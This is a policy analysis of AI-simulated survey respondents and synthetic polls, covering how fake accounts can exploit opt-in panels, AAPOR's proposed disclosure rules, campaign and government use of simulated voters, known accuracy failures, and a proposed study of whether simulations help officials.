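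A probability panel is harder to exploit because nobody can sign up for it. Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center calculates that five fake accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, would bring in $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, each of which pays about $11, so using AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month.

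The same barrier works against people who manipulate polls for political reasons rather than for payment. To reverse a 1-point lead in a survey the size of Pew's in August, an attacker would need about 52 false answers and would have to recruit existing panelists without knowing who they are. Panelists can still use AI to write their own answers, but each panelist affects only one response. Face-to-face interviews, which the ANES and the General Social Survey use for part of their work, nearly eliminate the problem, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*.

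### What AAPOR's disclosures would expose

The AAPOR task force (Rothschild and colleagues) proposes two levels of disclosure. The first would apply whenever AI interviews people, answers in their place or analyses the data. Researchers would have to state what the AI did, whether and how humans checked its work, and how many people responded. They would also have to label simulated answers clearly and could not call the result a "poll" or "survey", which rules out the term "synthetic poll". The task force's model statement for a simulation also includes a note that the simulation has no margin of error.

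The enhanced disclosures are for studies that others should be able to reproduce, and the task force urges journals to require them. They include:

- how and when the researchers used the model, and why they chose it
- its name and version, and any extra training for survey tasks
- documents the model could consult
- prompts, general instructions and code
- settings such as temperature, and the number of runs
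- known biases

Researchers who use a vendor's product may leave out details that the vendor keeps secret. The task force places no obligations on vendors, so someone who buys a synthetic poll may have little to disclose.

The required disclosures would work best against simulated results presented as polls. A reporter could hardly have missed "human respondents: 0" at the top of Heartland Forward's release, and the Public Sentiment Institute would have had to disclose that it had 373 human respondents. A fabricator like Median could still lie, but would have to invent details that reporters can check.

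Neither level of disclosure would reliably expose a sponsor who published the most favorable of 66 runs. The enhanced disclosures include the number of runs but not the configurations the sponsor tried and dropped. If the model were still available, an outsider with the prompts and code could repeat the simulation under other settings and notice that most results were near 48%, not 57%. Registering the configuration before the first run would give better protection.

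If a developer's influence has biased a model, disclosing the model's name and version helps mainly after someone discovers the bias, because readers can then tell which results it may have affected. A list of the documents the model consulted could reveal planted articles, but most researchers can't disclose what text a commercial model learned from because they don't know. Comparing the model's answers with new human answers could reveal the resulting error, though not its cause.

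The checklist helps least with AI agents in human polls, because it covers researchers' use of AI, not respondents'. A pollster who failed to notice 52 agents would in good faith report them as human respondents. AAPOR's older rules are more useful here because they call for pollsters to explain how they constructed their sample, so readers can see whether people could sign themselves up.

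## Simulated voters in party and government decisions

Disclosure rules apply to published results, but parties and governments keep most of their opinion research private. An error in a private simulation can influence which policy a minister drops or which voters a campaign visits, and outsiders cannot notice it.

### Who uses simulated voters

Campaign strategists have experimented with simulated voters since at least 2022. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes one of them, apparently Boris Johnson's former adviser Dominic Cummings, who had asked simulated swing voters and Trump supporters about Trump running again. The strategist found the answers "indistinguishable from real people", but sounding like real people is a much easier test than predicting what they will say.

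By April 2026, Republican strategists were using at least two such tools for the midterms, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). They used Aaru to simulate an area's voters, poll them on candidates and test campaign ads on them. They loaded polls and news stories into MiroFish and asked how an event such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters. Democrats were slower to adopt AI of any kind. One Democratic pollster told Silver Bulletin (*AI polls are fake polls*) that any campaigns using simulated respondents were keeping very quiet about it.

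*It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that in Britain, the company Prime Radiant is developing a tool for a mayoral election. Canvassers could ask it which topics to bring up on each street and get suggestions based on simulated residents. Key also cites a Spectator report that Morgan McSweeney, then Downing Street chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters in 2025.

Apart from that report, there is little evidence that governments use simulated voters. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes growing use but doesn't name any government. Ben Warner of Electric Twin, formerly Boris Johnson's chief data adviser, complains in Government Transformation's *Permission to go* about how hard it is to sell to the British government. Prime Radiant's co-founder told Key that policymakers have little interest in synthetic results because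 the results lack credibility. Vendors have good reason to exaggerate demand, so their accounts of weak demand are fairly believable.

Ministers may be tempted by simulated voters because they could test policies on them in private. As Key points out, possible Budget measures often leak before the announcement, which shows how the public would react. If the government then drops a measure, it appears to have made a U-turn on a policy it never announced.

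None of these accounts describes a decision that a simulation changed, so the effects on actual policy are unknown.

### When a party may use a simulated focus group

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for parties that want to simulate focus groups, which are guided discussions among about six to ten people. The researchers, who work at universities, base their rules on earlier research rather than on a test of their own.

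They first ask what the party wants from the group. The party needs real people if it wants to understand how voters form and justify their views, even when little depends on the result. A simulation may help it compare messages or see how an attack might affect them. How much it helps depends on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the simulation is tied to real voters.

| Use of the result | Minimum for comparing messages | Minimum for understanding voters |
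|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Personas made from a prompt alone | Human focus group |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Simulation based on data about real voters, ideally checked with people | Human focus group |
| High-stakes decisions, such as paid advertising | Simulation checked with people, then human groups or experiments before launch | Human focus group |

Claudio Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), says some decisions are too risky to base on a simulation, such as joining an alliance with another party.

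The rule for understanding voters is strict because simulated discussions have known weaknesses. Models tend to agree too readily, which can produce a false consensus. They can also drift from their personas. Novelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which simulated partisans debating each other kept returning to the model's usual views. In another 2024 experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, simulated participants repeated themselves and soon stopped producing new ideas. A text-only simulation also misses tone, interruptions and silences.

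The evidence for the more permissive rule is weaker. Novelli and colleagues assume that a simulation becomes more trustworthy when it uses more data about real voters. But the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built were hardly more accurate when given far more data. Checking the results with real people is therefore probably a better safeguard than adding data.

Using simulations only to narrow down a list also carries more risk than the table implies. Suppose a party simulates reactions to ten slogans and tests the best three on people. If the simulation is no better than chance, the party will discard the best slogan 70% of the time and never find out, because it doesn't test that slogan on voters. A simulation that is better than chance would lose the best slogan less often, but the party can't know how much less often unless it also tests a few of the rejected slogans on people.

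Novelli and colleagues expect problems inside parties too. A faction could commission simulations until one supports its position. Staff who can get a simulated answer within hours may stop running human focus groups and lose the ability to interpret them. The paper supports the second concern with research on automation in other fields, where unused skills decline, but has no evidence from parties.

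To limit these risks, the paper recommends that parties document each simulation, have one team commission it and another interpret it, and let an internal critic request a human focus group. It also recommends that outsiders audit high-stakes uses. It would ban three uses even if the simulation were accurate: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, discouraging targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The paper concedes that someone would have to enforce these bans.

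### What polls do in a democracy

Officials learn from elections which candidates people prefer, but little about what they think of a particular policy. Between elections, officials hear mostly from people who write, donate or protest. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996) that these activities take money, time and skill, so officials hear more from people who have them. A good random sample gives everyone the same chance of being heard, including people who would never contact an official.

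Broockman and Skovron found in *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents* that American state legislators typically misjudge their constituents' views on major issues by 15 percentage points and usually overestimate how conservative those views are. One reason could be that Republicans are more likely to contact officials. In the 2012 ANES, 23% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats had contacted their member of Congress, though these figures don't prove that unequal contact causes the error.

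Critics have long doubted that polls simply report what the public thinks. In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), the sociologist Herbert Blumer objected that polls count isolated individuals equally, while public opinion forms through discussion and reaches officials through groups with unequal influence. Novelli and colleagues likewise insist on human focus groups so they can observe people influencing each other.

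Pierre Bourdieu, also a sociologist, went further in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), arguing that polls rest on the false assumptions that everyone has an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. Asking for an opinion can therefore create one. George Bishop and colleagues demonstrated this in 1980, when about a third of the people they asked gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist.

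Simulated respondents can make Bourdieu's problem worse because they tend to give opinions even where many people have none, as on zoning in Verasight's first test. But the critics' objections also apply to the human polls that simulations would replace. An essay on Portside argues that polling has turned politics into market research, whereas parties with mass memberships once forced leaders to listen to their members. On that view, replacing polls with simulations would continue the same shift.

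### Opinion that changes after training

Officials often commission a poll in response to a recent event, such as a debate, a scandal or a policy announcement. In *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for a campaign trade magazine, Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters think. The model's answer may sound reasonable even though no voters were asked.

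Good evidence shows that models can miss such changes. The clearest case is the simulated liberals and conservatives who held outdated positions on Ukraine. Another comes from the by-election in Makerfield, in the north of England, on 18 June 2026. According to the University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026), the academics James Ransom and Richard Whittle had six models vote as members of a simulated electorate of 42,265 people. They did this on election day, when the models couldn't have known the result. Each simulated voter received the list of 14 candidates and a short briefing.

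Four of the six models predicted a victory for the right-wing party Reform UK, but Labour's Andy Burnham won by 54.8% to 34.5%. The models' estimates of Reform's share ranged from 38.5% to 80.5%. Most did not account for Burnham's personal appeal, tactical voting against Reform, or support for a new party, Restore Britain, which won 6.8%.

The personas contained only age, sex, ethnicity and household deprivation, and leaving out past votes and party ties may explain some of the error. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, came fairly close, with 60.7% for Burnham, but a campaign wouldn't have known beforehand which model would be accurate.

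*Using AI for Political Polling* suggests letting each simulated respondent read the news that a similar person would read. Tests of giving models current information have been disappointing so far, both for Verasight's THESEUS and for the models that Parikh and colleagues studied. A model also can't learn from the news how people will react to a policy that ministers haven't announced, and private simulations are most attractive for such policies.

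### Groups that look too different or too similar

Tests by Pew and Verasight showed that simulations often misstate the differences between groups. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes and had trouble with less common groups. It is less clear how such errors affect what politicians do.

Suppose 55% of homeowners and 65% of renters support a housing plan, and the two groups are equally large. A model that exaggerates the difference might estimate 35% and 85%. Overall support is 60% in both cases, but a minister relying on these estimates would wrongly conclude that most homeowners oppose the plan. A model that understates differences could instead hide a group's strong objections. No study has shown either mistake changing a decision.

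A simulation can also miss a change within one group. In Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump. A model may estimate their views reasonably well until those views shift.

### Effects on opinion and on later models

Politicians also influence opinion by telling people what the public wants. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, worries in the interview with Karpas that leaders will get their picture of the public from AI and then present it to the public as reality.

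Experimental evidence supports part of this mechanism. *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014), by Neil Malhotra and David Rothschild, who later co-chaired AAPOR's task force, found that telling people about poll results can change their support for a policy. A published synthetic result could have the same effect if people believed it, but no study described here has tested this.

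Synthetic results could also affect later models through their training text. Suppose every new model learns public opinion from published polls and adds an error of *b* points of its own. If a share *s* of those polls is synthetic and repeats the previous model's error, the new model's error is

*b* + *s* × previous error

Over many generations, the error approaches *b*/(1 − *s*). With an error of 4 points per model, it grows to 4.4 points if a tenth of the polls are synthetic and to 8 points if half are. The danger is therefore small as long as human polls dominate. Nobody has measured such a cycle, so this is only an argument. Developers could also filter out synthetic polls if pollsters labelled them. Gallup has ruled out using simulated responses for its published population estimates, which helps keep its long-running results out of the cycle.

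### Unexpected answers and refusals

People sometimes tell a pollster or canvasser about a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The Zhang experiment cited by Novelli and colleagues provides some evidence that simulated voters do this less, because the simulated discussions quickly ran out of new ideas. One pollster told Silver Bulletin about reports that early simulated respondents couldn't be made as racist, sexist or negative as people. This evidence is second-hand, but a party relying on such simulations could underestimate hostility to its candidate and prepare badly for the campaign.

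A refusal can be informative too. If many tenants of one landlord refuse to discuss their rent, a canvasser may suspect that they are afraid. Simulated tenants would answer, so a party that relied on them would miss this sign.

Refusing to talk to a canvasser also gives people some control over what a party learns about them, but they can't stop a campaign from simulating the residents of their street. eWEEK argues that communities should be able to see, challenge and correct how a simulation represents them, and that simulations must not replace consultations required by law. These arguments are about people's rights and would apply even if every simulated answer were accurate.

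### The case for a rough estimate

Simulations did worse than polls in Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate races, but that comparison is irrelevant where there is no poll. Most American state legislators have no recent survey of their own district on the bill they are considering. Warner recalls that officials working on the British government's plan for green industry had no survey data on many questions and no time to collect any. Warner now sells a product meant to solve this problem, but many officials must have faced it.

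Without a simulation, these officials often have to guess. The state legislators' guesses were typically off by 15 points, which is about the error one would get by asking 7 to 11 randomly chosen constituents, depending on how the errors are averaged. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* estimated that, on new poll questions from autumn 2026, current models were about as accurate as asking between 7 and 49 people. The better models might therefore beat many legislators' guesses. The comparison is rough, because the models mostly estimated national opinion, while the legislators estimated opinion in their own districts.

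Even a simulation that is worse than the politician's guess can improve it. Suppose the guess has a typical error of 15 points and the simulation has one of 20, and the two errors are unrelated. If the politician gives the guess 64% of the weight and the simulation 36%, the typical error of the combined estimate is

√(15² × 20² / (15² + 20²)) = 12 points

The benefit shrinks if the politician and the simulation err in the same direction, and disappears once their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The benefit also depends on the politician using the simulation as one clue among several, since relying on it alone would raise their error from 15 points to 20.

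The 2024 essay *Using AI for Political Polling* makes a broader case for rough estimates, arguing that imperfect data is good enough to track changes over time or compare groups, even though small errors matter in a close election. Since then, changes over time and group differences have turned out to be two of the things that simulations get wrong most often.

An official may also have cheap options that are better than simulation. A random sample of 100 people has a typical error of 5 points on an evenly split question and would cost less than $500 at Verasight's prices, though a panel may not have 100 members in one district. Another option is regression with poststratification, which Broockman and Skovron used because district polls were missing. The case for simulation is therefore strongest when someone must decide within hours on a question that no survey has asked.

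### A study that would compare the options

To test whether simulations help officials, researchers could choose districts and policy questions that have no existing polls and ask each official to estimate public support. They would then randomly assign each official to receive a simulation, a regression estimate, a poll of 100 people or nothing, and ask for a second estimate. The researchers would have to save the simulations before interviewing a large probability sample in each district as the benchmark. An estimate from another statistical model couldn't serve as the benchmark because it might share errors with the methods being tested.

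The number of comparisons matters more than the number of simulated respondents. Suppose simulations reduce an official's error by 5 points on average, but this improvement varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a simple before-and-after comparison needs

(2.8 × 15 / 5)² = about 71 cases

Comparing the simulation with another kind of information would require roughly twice as many officials in each group. Several questions from the same district provide less evidence than the same number from different districts, because errors within a district are probably related.

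Some of the questions should concern events that happen after the researchers choose the model. The researchers should also score the estimates for groups within each district. eWEEK describes a method for doing this from the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help govern AI. A model receives a group's traits and some of its members' earlier answers, then predicts the full range of their answers to a new question. The prediction is scored against the members' actual answers.

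More accurate estimates of public opinion might not change what officials think or do. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* discusses research by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial difficulties but kept the same opinions after learning the correct figures. The study would therefore have to record officials' votes or spending decisions as well as their estimates. It should also follow the officials for a year or more to see whether those with access to simulations hold fewer public meetings and commission fewer polls.
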